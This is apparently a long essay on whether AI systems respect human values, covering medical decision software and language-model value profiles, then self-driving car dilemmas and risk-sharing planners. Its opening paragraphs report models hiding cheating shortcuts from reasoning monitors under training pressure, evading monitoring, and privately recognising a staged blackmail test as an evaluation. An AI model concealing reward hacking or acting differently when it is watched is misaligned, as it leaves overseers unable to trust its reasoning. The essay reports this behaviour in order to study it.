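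Training can widen the gap between the reasoning a model writes and what it does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's safety report for Gemini 4 Argon on a training run that put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61% rarer in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The run with pressure was small and not part of any released product, but the mechanism is simple enough to worry about elsewhere, since the model learned to drop the words that the pressure targeted.

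According to the same report, in a passage quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. That may not be enough, because more capable models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written steps, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

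Other researchers think the pessimism has gone too far. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, credit their team at Google DeepMind with moving the field away from the belief that written reasoning is often unfaithful. The best argument for their side is that a model can use a hint without writing anything down, but it needs written steps to solve a hard problem, so it can't easily leave them out. Gemini 4 Argon fits this pattern. It can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but it does worse on hard tasks when it tries. If the argument is right, a language model's reasoning is a better guide to how it worked through a puzzling set of symptoms than to how it recognised a common rash.

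Researchers can also try to bypass a model's written reasoning and translate its internal activity into text. Anthropic did this when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a staged scenario in which the model could blackmail an engineer. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the model refused and never wrote that the scenario might be a test, but the translation of its internal activity included the phrase "safety evaluation context". However, the translator is itself a network trained to produce text from which another network can rebuild the original activity, and such text is not necessarily true. Rudin's objection to second-hand explanations therefore applies here too. Lindsey still considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect internal activity directly, because written reasoning may become a poorer guide.

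A doctor can get some value from a language model's stated reasons without knowing whether they reflect how it reached its answer. If the model suggests kidney failure and cites a potassium level of 6.1, the doctor can look up the blood test and judge whether it supports the diagnosis. The test result is equally good evidence whether or not it influenced the model. But the doctor can't tell from this check whether the model would have given the same diagnosis without that result, which a developer needs to know to predict how the model will diagnose the next patient.

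## Human values inside a medical recommendation

A doctor can check a potassium level against a blood test, but no test shows how much discomfort a patient should accept in return for a longer life. Medical advice depends on value judgements like this as well as on facts. The third premise of the concern is that developers have not built AI systems to respect the values at stake. People often put this by saying that AI doesn't understand human values, which can mean any of three things:

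1. The system has no mind that feels anything or cares about anyone.
2. The system lacks information about what people value.
3. The system's recommendations don't fit what people value.

A doctor may care about a patient and know that she dreads going to hospital, but still pressure her to go. IDx-DR, the eye-screening program, has no feelings and no information about anyone's wishes, but most people with damaged retinas would want the referral it gives them. Patients are harmed when recommendations don't fit what they value, so the most important thing to test is whether they fit. Many people still object to a machine without feelings making the decision at all.

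### Why people object

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies with online participants from the United States and Canada. In the first six, each participant read about either a person or a machine in charge of a serious decision, then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or machine to make it.

| Decision | Result participants read about | Person | Machine |
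|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | None | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Parole | None | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
| Missile strike on a terrorist | Four children die and the terrorist survives | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| The same strike | Success or failure, averaged | 3.53 | 1.90 |
| The same surgery | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

In the surgery story, a boy hit by a car will probably be paralysed for life without an operation. The operation has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Even when the operation succeeded, participants thought it less acceptable for a machine to have chosen it. So they had some reason to object besides expecting machines to choose badly.

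Bigman and Gray suspected that people want the decision to come from something with a mind. They asked participants to rate how well the person or machine could think and plan, and how much it could feel things such as pain and fear. In the parole study, the machine scored 2.73 out of 5 for thinking and 1.20 for feeling, compared with 3.88 and 3.70 for the human panel. Statistically, these ratings accounted for some of the gap in acceptability in the parole study and all of it in the surgery studies. When the surgery succeeded, only the ratings for thinking helped explain the gap.

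That analysis can't prove that doubts about machine minds cause the aversion. A further experiment, in which a human colonel always made the decision, gives better evidence that they do. Participants found his missile strike more acceptable when he was described as having a greater capacity for thought (3.27 against 2.71) or for feeling (3.24 against 2.76). But when the medical machine spoke in an expressive voice and described its emotions, its score for feeling rose from 1.14 to 1.95, and people did not find its decision significantly more acceptable.

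People much preferred the machine to advise rather than decide. Of 100 participants who chose how to decide on the boy's surgery, 64 wanted the doctor to decide with the machine's advice, 32 wanted the doctor alone and 4 wanted the machine alone. Hospitals mostly use the first arrangement, although trials of doctors working with AI give only mixed evidence that it improves decisions.

The aversion is poor evidence that machines are dangerous, because participants' ratings hardly changed with the machine's performance. Some read about a machine with a 95% success rate and others about one with a 75% success rate, and the difference in how acceptable they found it was not statistically significant. Performance mattered more when people could compare the doctor and the machine directly. When both succeeded 75% of the time, 7% chose the machine. When the machine succeeded 95% of the time and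 the doctor still succeeded 75% of the time, 72% chose the machine and 28% chose the doctor, who would fail five times as often.

The aversion does reflect something people value. A patient who wants a person to make a life-and-death decision loses something if a machine makes it, even if the operation succeeds, and a hospital that conceals the machine's role takes away the patient's chance to object. But the participants were judging strangers' cases, at a time when few people had ever asked a chatbot for medical advice. Patients deciding about their own care today may feel differently.

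### The value judgement in a diagnosis

A person who sets a diagnostic program's threshold makes a value judgement, and so does a doctor who decides how probable a disease must be before treating it. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* credits the standard rule for choosing that probability to a 1975 paper by Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer.

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. B, the benefit of needed treatment, is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it. H, the harm of needless treatment, is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it. Treating the patient brings an average gain of p × B and an average loss of (1 − p) × H, so treatment is worthwhile if

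p × B > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (H + B) > H, so the rule is to treat if

p > H / (H + B)

If H is 1 and B is 9, the doctor should treat any patient whose probability of disease is above 10%. If H is 1 and B is 4, the threshold is 20%. Two patients with a 15% probability of disease should therefore get different advice if their values differ in this way.

The medical facts can be the same for both patients. Suppose a disease causes strokes in 30% of the people who have it, a drug halves this risk, and the drug causes serious bleeding in 1.5% of everyone who takes it. Among 100 people with the disease, the drug prevents 15 strokes and causes 1.5 cases of serious bleeding. For a patient who thinks serious bleeding is as bad as a stroke, H is 1.5 and B is 15 − 1.5 = 13.5, or nine times as much. For a patient who thinks it is twice as bad, H is 3 and B is 15 − 3 = 12,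 or four times as much. This calculation follows *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018), which adds to the rule a weight for how bad the patient considers the harms of treatment.

A program that recommended the drug to everyone with a 15% probability would be wrong for one of these patients, even if it had calculated the probability perfectly. Better accuracy removes only disagreements of fact between a system and its user. *Owning Decisions* distinguishes these from disagreements of value, which it describes as especially pressing.

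The rule also works in reverse, so anyone who knows a program's threshold can calculate the values it implies. A program that recommends treatment above a 10% probability of disease implies that the benefit of needed treatment is nine times the harm of needless treatment. At 2%, the implied benefit is 49 times the harm. A hospital could ask a developer to defend that ratio, which should vary with the disease, as it does when doctors decide. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives the example of malaria, which doctors may treat even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly. Before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lump in the lung, they want to be almost certain that it is cancer.

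A program can avoid this judgement by reporting only the probability and leaving the doctor and patient to weigh it. This is a sensible design for a program that advises on treatment, but one that acts alone, like IDx-DR, can't leave the decision to them.

Doctors' own thresholds are not always well founded either. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, many guidelines for patients who have had a blood clot class a five-year risk of another clot above 30% as high and a risk of 15% as intermediate, but it isn't clear how anyone calculated these cut-offs. The rule is also only as good as the values that go into it, and patients may find it hard to put a number on how much worse a bleed is than a stroke.

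### Cost in place of need

Developers also make a value judgement when they choose what a program should predict. Many American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to pick patients for extra care, such as help from nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used program at a large academic hospital. They had the scores and health records of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients and knew what the program predicted, which outsiders rarely do.

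The program used a year of insurance claims to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for the extra-care programme, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile. Cost was a plausible proxy for need, since sicker people's care usually costs more.

However, care for Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to a clinic or taking time off work, distrust of the health system, and discrimination. Because of the lower costs, the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8. If the scores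 had reflected illness equally well for both groups, Black patients would have made up 46.5% of those selected automatically, instead of 17.7%.

The program was biased even though it did not use race as an input. An accuracy test would not have exposed the bias, because it would have compared predicted costs with actual costs, and the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups. As with the asthma patients, the program's predictions were accurate but were the wrong basis for recommending care.

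Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new programs on the hospital's data to predict different things. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the program predicted total cost, and 26.7% were Black when it predicted flare-ups of chronic illness. The illness program was worse at finding expensive patients, since its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost program. A hospital would have reason to prefer the cost program if it mainly wants to cut spending, or the illness program if it mainly wants to help the sickest patients, and the data can't show which aim is better.

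Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking the sickest patients at each score would have raised the figure to 26.9%. Practical rules about who could join also affected enrolment, so the small difference doesn't reflect doctors' judgement alone.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls the wider problem "algorithmic value imposition". On this view, developers impose their own idea of good care when they choose what a system should optimise and what counts as an error. No choice of target is neutral, including that of the program that predicts illness, which most people would probably think fairer. The problem with the cost program was that its target did not suit its purpose, and hospitals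 could easily mistake its score for a measure of need.

Replacing the wrong target was also fairly easy, and much easier than changing the habits of thousands of doctors would have been. Chicago Booth reports that the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target combining cost and illness, which cut the bias by 86% on one measure.

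### What language models recommend when doctors disagree

A language model that gives medical advice has no single threshold or target to inspect, so researchers have to infer its values from its choices. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this called ValuePrism, with 50 dilemmas that each have two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed.

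The test uses four values that are standard in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). For each option, the researchers recorded +1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it violates the value and 0 if it does neither. Subtracting the second option's marks from the first option's gives a difference, Δ, for each value. The researchers then looked for the weights, w, that best explain somebody's choices across all 50 cases:

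log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

Here p is the probability of choosing the first option. Suppose the first option is better for beneficence and nonmaleficence and worse for autonomy and justice, by one mark each. A person with weights of 1.5 for autonomy, 0.5 for beneficence, 0.5 for nonmaleficence and 0.2 for justice would have a total of −0.7 and choose the first option about 33% of the time. The method then converts the weights into shares that add up to 100%, which form the person's or model's value profile.

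Twenty-five American physicians answered each of the 50 cases once, and 12 language models answered each case ten times. In 24 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, and the models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most. They usually discussed the values on both sides before choosing, so someone reading a single answer would see the disagreement but not how consistently the model chose the same option.

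Eight of the 12 models had profiles within the individual physicians' range. The other four, GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a weight of 6.1% to 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group. The difference is troubling because the cases stated what the patient or the patient's representative wanted. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, and their profiles may differ.

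Falling within the physicians' range is a fairly lenient test. The researchers estimated each physician's profile from only 50 answers, and for 14 of the 25 they could not show that the physician favoured any value over the others. The marks for each option are also debatable. When other physicians re-marked the cases without seeing the original marks, any two of them agreed only 59% of the time. With the new marks, the full ranking of the four values stayed the same for only two models. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less, so that comparison is more trustworthy than any claim about which value a model ranks second or third.

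Chandak and colleagues worry most about a single model advising very large numbers of people. Suppose 1,000 patients face a case on which physicians split 55 to 45. If each patient sees a different doctor, about 550 get one recommendation and 450 get the other, but if they all use the same model, nearly all get the same recommendation. The 12 models differed from each other about as much as the physicians did, but this variety doesn't help a patient whose clinic uses only one model.

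The models' consistency is not a fault in itself. The researchers compared one model's repeated answers with the answers of 25 different people, and did not test how often a single physician would change their mind. A model that recommended locking up the same psychiatric patient at random 45% of the time would be worse than a consistent one. Disagreement among doctors also does not mean that each patient gets the advice that suits them, since the advice depends partly on which doctor is available. But patients lose the chance of a useful second opinion if the next clinic uses the same model.

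### Whether the advice changes with the patient's wishes

A better test of a model's respect for a patient's values is whether its advice changes when the patient states a preference. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on two cases. One was a cancer patient on chemotherapy who had no primary-care doctor, and the other was a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu gave each model both cases with no stated preference and with 12 different ones, such as valuing quality of life over length of life, for a total of 104 trials. In each trial, the model rated its own recommendation from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive).

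When patients stated no preference, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, DeepSeek-R1's averaged 3, and those of the other two models averaged 2. A patient who says nothing about their wishes could therefore get noticeably more aggressive advice from one model than from another. Every model acknowledged stated preferences every time, but the average change in rating ranged from about 0.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1. When the preference had an obvious direction, Gemini 3 Pro's rating moved that way 62.5% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's always did.

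Basu mistakenly describes these changes as 3% to 7% of the maximum possible. The ratings run from 1 to 5, so the largest possible change is 4 points, and 0.5 to 1.1 points is 13% to 27% of that. Basu's own index of sensitivity gives the same figures, 0.13 to 0.27. Even these percentages understate how responsive the models were, because a model that starts at 3 can move only 2 points in either direction. The average also includes preferences that need not make treatment more or less aggressive, such as wanting a larger role in the decision.

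It is also unclear how much the advice should have changed. Under the treatment rule, a patient with a 60% probability of disease should be treated whether their threshold is 10% or 20%, so a model would be right to give the same advice in both cases. To show that a model's advice changed too little, a study needs cases where the patient's preference should change the decision, and doctors to judge by how much. Basu's study had neither. It also used only two cases, asked each question once and relied on the models' ratings of their own advice. It is a useful pilot of a method but weak evidence about how any of these models treats patients in general.

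Models constantly acknowledged patients' values but changed their recommendations only modestly, and this still matters for oversight. A doctor who reads that a model has taken a patient's wishes into account may stop checking whether it did. A simple check is to ask again with the opposite preference and see whether the recommendation changes. Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to respond better. Two helped slightly, including one that had it score each treatment against the patient's values, but none made a statistically significant difference.

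### Whether software should adapt to each patient

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best*, argues that if value judgements in treatment software are fixed and hidden, medicine could move back towards paternalism, where the doctor decides what is good for the patient. Her example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* criticises the system for ranking treatments by how much they lengthened life, without considering its quality. If a patient would prefer six comfortable months to ten miserable ones, the system might rank the best treatment for her near the bottom. McDougall proposes "value-flexible" AI that would respond to each patient's values and goals and help doctors to discuss them.

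In principle, the treatment rule can take the patient's values into account. The software estimates the probability of disease and the effects of each treatment, the patient states how bad each outcome would be, and the ranking follows from both. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objected that McDougall had failed to separate giving advice from making a decision. On his view, if the doctor and patient still decide, a list ranked by length of life is only one piece of evidence. *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits their exchange. Di Nucci's reply would be good if people treated advice as mere evidence, but experiments on automation bias show that doctors often follow a program's suggestion even when it is wrong. Di Nucci also expects machine learning to personalise medicine by using large amounts of data. More data can improve the estimate of a patient's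 risk, but it doesn't reveal how much she minds the side effects.

Even a patient matched to software with suitable aims needs to know the reasons for its advice. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes a hypothetical patient, Alice, who would accept severe discomfort to live long enough to see her granddaughter. Software trained to maximise length of life seems right for her, but she wants the extra time only if it is long enough for her to see the child. The software might recommend comfort care because it estimates that chemotherapy would not give her that time. Neither Alice nor her doctor could tell whether the advice suited her without knowing the reason for it. Basu reports that a symposium on responsible AI in healthcare has proposed "Values In the Model" labels, similar to nutrition labels, to disclose a system's default leanings. These labels would help a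 hospital choose a product, but they would not help Alice decide whether to have chemotherapy.

Defenders of AI reply that doctors impose their values on patients too. Veatch argues in *The Puzzling Case of the Broken Arm* that value judgements underlie almost all medical procedures, even the treatment of a fracture. Chandak and colleagues cite research showing that physicians' beliefs about appropriate treatment predict regional differences in American health spending better than patients' preferences do. Disagreements within their own panel also suggest that a patient's treatment can depend on which doctor is on duty.

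This reply shows that medicine involved value judgments before software arrived, but it doesn't excuse software that ignores the patient. A patient can look for a doctor who shares her priorities, but she can't avoid a program she doesn't know her clinic is using. A hospital, however, can test a model on the same 50 dilemmas before buying it and again after every update, and few hospitals would ask their doctors to go through such repeated testing.

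Adapting a recommendation to the patient's values makes most sense when the patient bears the consequences. Someone choosing between a stroke risk and a bleeding risk is deciding mainly about her own life, so her values should decide. But if a hospital has 100 places on an extra-care programme and 1,000 patients who want one, it can't choose among them by following each patient's wishes. Somebody has to decide openly what counts as need. Otherwise, if the hospital uses software that predicts cost, predicted cost will become the measure of need without anyone having discussed it.

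## Human values inside a driving decision

Unlike a patient choosing her own treatment, a passenger who wants to hurry past a cyclist is also deciding about someone else's safety. Driving software makes such choices all the time. It cares about neither person, but its choices can still match or conflict with what people value.

Research on these choices began with an extreme case, a car that cannot avoid hitting someone. The case comes from a philosophers' thought experiment in which the driver of a runaway trolley can steer it away from five people and into one. In one later version, a bystander can save the five by flipping a switch that diverts the trolley into one person. In another, the bystander can save them by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. Hölzer's *Enter Technico* (2025) cites a study in which about 90% of people approved of flipping the switch but only about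 10% approved of pushing the man. Both acts kill one person to save five, so people don't judge by numbers alone.

### The Moral Machine

In June 2016 researchers opened the Moral Machine, a website that asked the public what a self-driving car should do in an unavoidable crash. Visitors saw drawings of each crash and chose whether the car should stay on course or swerve. Either choice killed one group of up to five characters and spared another. The characters included babies, doctors, homeless people, criminals and pets. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

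The site varied nine factors at once, including the number of characters, their age and sex, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. The researchers could then estimate the effect of each factor, averaged over the others, as the difference between the chances of sparing the two kinds of character. For age the difference was 0.49, so visitors spared the younger side roughly 75% of the time and the older side 25%.

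Visitors most strongly preferred sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also favoured women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

The researchers sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in an Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, than in a Western cluster of North America and much of Europe. It was strongest in a Southern cluster made up mainly of Latin America and countries with French influence. People in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. People from poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

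These differences are mostly in how strong the preferences are, which makes a common rule easier to imagine, but a carmaker selling worldwide would still have to decide whose preferences to follow. The visitors chose to take part, so their 40 million answers may not represent the views of their countries. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as decisive.

### Cars that sacrifice their passengers

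Some members of the same team had already found a conflict between what people approve of and what they would buy. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans. In one, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In another, average approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it would save only one pedestrian.

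Survey participants who imagined riding with a family member rated their likelihood of buying a car that minimised deaths at a median of 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for one that protected its passengers. People would like other people's cars to sacrifice passengers when that saves more lives, but if buyers chose freely, most would buy cars that protect their passengers.

A law could require all self-driving cars to minimise deaths, but most participants disliked that idea too. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the law could increase deaths by delaying the switch to safer cars. If self-driving cars would prevent 10% of America's roughly 40,000 annual road deaths, a one-year delay would mean 4,000 more deaths. To reduce deaths overall, the law would have to prevent more than that in crashes where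 a car can sacrifice its passenger to save others. However, the survey questions were hypothetical and asked in 2015, and the researchers expected attitudes to change.

### Rare cases and uncertain outcomes

Critics reply that cars will hardly ever face such a choice. Nobody knows how often they will, as Awad and colleagues concede, because drivers who die in crashes can't report a dilemma and survivors may not have noticed one. Defenders answer that with millions of cars on the road, even unlikely events will happen, and engineers need a rule beforehand. The software will do something in such a case, but the rule could be as simple as braking in lane, the default Hölzer recommends.

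A more serious objection is that the Moral Machine left out uncertainty. Its characters were certain to die or survive, and the car always had correct information about who they were. Suppose a car can brake in its lane and hit two pedestrians slowly, with a 10% chance of killing each, or swerve and hit one at higher speed, with a 40% chance of killing that person. Minimising the number of people hit would mean swerving, but minimising expected deaths would mean braking, which has 0.2 expected deaths compared with 0.4 for swerving. Real software may not even detect how many people are there. The software in Tempe never classified the woman as a pedestrian, so a rule about her age would have been useless.

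According to Hölzer, the philosophers Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair defend dilemmas in a 2025 book by comparing them to laboratory experiments, which strip away detail to isolate one moral question. This is a good defence of using dilemmas to test principles, but Hölzer objects that a regulator also has to say how a small chance of death weighs against a large chance of a broken leg.

### Offering people equal treatment

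The Moral Machine made visitors choose who would die, so nobody could answer that sex or status should not count. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain and gave about half of them a third option, treating both groups equally. Among those forced to choose, 87.7% saved women over men, but 97.9% of those given the third option chose equal treatment.

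In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's survey mentioned killing and the third did not. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this and run a second survey, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for ignoring sex was still 92.6%. But Awad and colleagues pointed out that for half the questions, the share choosing equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first survey.

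They also released data from 585,531 Moral Machine users who had set sliders to show how much each factor should count, with equal treatment at the midpoint. For sex, fitness and social status, the most common setting was equal treatment. For age, most users still favoured the young, whereas about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants had preferred equal treatment. The sliders started at an estimate drawn from each user's earlier forced choices, which may have pulled the answers away from the midpoint. Both teams' evidence therefore indicates that people don't want cars to consider sex or status, but whether they want cars to consider age is unsettled.

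Telling a car to treat people equally also doesn't fully determine what it should do. *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman, 2025) gives the example of a car that is heading for a woman and could swerve, killing a man instead. Ignoring their sex doesn't determine who dies, because the car could choose at random, alternate between staying and swerving from one crash to the next, or always stay on course. When the three rules were tested, people liked always staying on course best. That rule is impartial, but it doesn't give the woman and the man an equal chance of surviving.

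### The German rule against choosing by personal features

In 2017 the German Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving proposed the first official guidelines for such choices. Rule 7 puts human life ahead of animal life, as most Moral Machine visitors did. Rule 9 forbids any distinction by personal features, such as age, which conflicts with those visitors' preference for the young. The commission left open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, and could not agree on whether a car should put its passengers ahead of other road users.

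Awad and colleagues argue that a government that gives children no priority will need to explain why, because there will be an outcry the first time a car kills a child in such a case. They don't argue that Germany should have followed the public on age. Defenders of the surveys also argue that people who dislike a car's rules may refuse to use it and so lose its safety benefits.

This is a good reason to find out what the public thinks, but it doesn't make the public right. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall calls some popular choices unethical, such as saving dogs before criminals. Even judgements that seem secure can change. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced the bystander at the switch and at first thought that diverting the trolley was permissible, but she later abandoned that view.

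In *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023) favour a compromise in which governments follow experts when they agree, and turn to public opinion when experts reasonably disagree but the public agrees, unless prejudice explains the public's view. If the German commission represents the experts' view, this approach supports its ban on using age.

The approach might instead favour saving the larger group, an option the commission left open. Paulo and Kirchmair's book cites Bigman and Gray's data as showing that 81.6% of people would save more lives even when they could choose equal treatment, and that 17.9% preferred equality. Hölzer reads the second survey's supplementary table the other way round, with most people preferring equality. The published exchange supports Paulo and Kirchmair. Awad and colleagues report that the question about saving more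 lives was the only one in the first survey where equal treatment was not the most common answer, and Bigman and Gray mention only one substantial change in the second survey, about people who break the law.

### Small risks in ordinary driving

Driving decisions involve value judgements long before a crash is unavoidable. When a car drives between a cyclist and a truck, moving left or right lowers the risk to one, raises the risk to the other, and changes the risk to the car's own passenger. *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from IEAI, a Munich institute for AI ethics, makes the same point about when a car brakes and how much distance it keeps.

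Suppose a car can pass a cyclist in two ways. The figures are in units of risk, where one unit could be a one-in-a-billion chance of death.

| Manoeuvre | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Total risk | Risk to the worse-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |

A planner that minimises total risk picks A, and a planner that minimises the worse-off person's risk picks B. Over a billion such manoeuvres, A would kill about four cyclists and one passenger, and B about three of each. Better sensors could make these estimates more accurate, but they couldn't show whether one fewer death overall justifies putting most of the danger on cyclists. Traffic law and custom narrow the options but usually don't settle the choice between two legal manoeuvres.

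Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, wrote a planner that makes such choices explicit. It generates many possible paths and calculates each road user's risk on each path as the probability of a collision multiplied by the likely harm. The harm estimate depends on things like speed, mass and whether the person is inside a vehicle, but not on age or sex. The planner avoids any path above a maximum acceptable risk unless there is no alternative. It then scores the remaining paths on comfort, progress and four ethical principles:

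- The average risk to everyone should be low.
- Risks should be similar between people.
- The worst harm that anyone could suffer should be as small as possible.
- Risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules, should count for less.

The weights on these principles can decide the outcome. Under the first two principles alone, A has an average risk of 2.5 and a gap of 3 between the two people, while B has an average risk of 3 and no gap. If average risk has a weight of 1 and the gap has a weight of w, A's total is 2.5 + 3w and B's is 3. The planner picks the lower total, so it switches from A to B once w exceeds one-sixth. Geisslinger and colleagues tested the planner with equal weights but left the actual weights to public agreement.

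Unlike the worse-off rule in the table, their third principle considers the severity of harm but ignores its probability. On its own, it would favour a 1% chance of a moderate injury, scored 0.5, over a one-in-a-million chance of the worst injury, scored 1, although the first risk is 5,000 times greater. The other principles weigh against such choices. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, criticised the planner for taking some principles out of context and combining principles that can conflict, according to Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*. Such conflict is hard to avoid, since A and B already set two reasonable principles against each other, but when a planner's weights are stated, people can at least see which principle takes priority.

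In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the planner put much less risk on other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, than a planner based only on the car's own risk, while the risk to the car was similar under both. But the harm to other road users in the simulated crashes was also similar, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute partly to the small number of crashes. They left out the responsibility principle, and the simulated traffic didn't react to the car.

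Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the earlier planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may detect that it has room, while the other driver doesn't know it is there. Their planner also estimates how well others can predict the car's movements. In one merging scenario, the car took a narrow gap when other drivers could predict it well and waited for a larger one when they couldn't.

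Across 683 simulated scenarios, a planner that considered everyone's perspective put 7.5% to 8.7% more risk on the car than a selfish one and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The percentages have different baselines, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the net benefit. A planner that considered only other people's perspectives did worst overall because it put so much risk on the car. The researchers set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, and real drivers may be harder to model.

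### Language models and undisclosed trade-offs

*Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) describes a 2025 test in which bin Ahmad and Takemoto gave 52 language models driving dilemmas from the Moral Machine and found that the larger models came closer to average human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) defends measuring the models' agreement with people on the grounds that these dilemmas have no objectively correct answer.

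Agreement with people is a poor target by itself. A model that matched the Moral Machine's averages would favour executives over homeless people, a preference that users dropped when they set the sliders. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tests 14 leading models and measures agreement with people separately from sensitivity to irrelevant features such as bribes. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adapts the passenger-sacrifice surveys so that a model answers both as a passenger and as an onlooker, the two roles in which people's answers differed. All these tests use written answers, which are weak evidence of how a car would choose its path.

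It is harder to find out what real fleets do. Bonnefon and colleagues reported in a 2023 review that the industry is very reluctant to say whether cars should favour passengers or other road users, since either answer could alienate customers or the public. In 2026 seven driverless-vehicle companies refused to tell Senator Markey even how often remote staff intervene, a much less sensitive figure. A company whose network learned from recordings of human drivers may have no explicit weighting of passengers against other people to disclose.

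Outsiders could still infer a trade-off from a car's behaviour. If the car gives a cyclist's risk weight c and its passenger's risk weight p, it prefers A to B when 4c + p < 3c + 3p, or c < 2p. A car that repeatedly chooses B therefore gives the cyclist's risk at least twice the weight of the passenger's, and one that repeatedly chooses A gives it at most twice the weight. A regulator could run such tests in simulation without access to the company's code, if it had good independent estimates of the risks.

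## What counts as a departure from human norms

The concern's fourth premise is that a machine's conduct can depart from human norms and do harm before anyone corrects it. Testing this premise requires specifying which of the three kinds of norm the machine has departed from, because a car could weigh a cyclist's risk against its passenger's in a way that everyone accepts and still endanger people by how it behaves in traffic.

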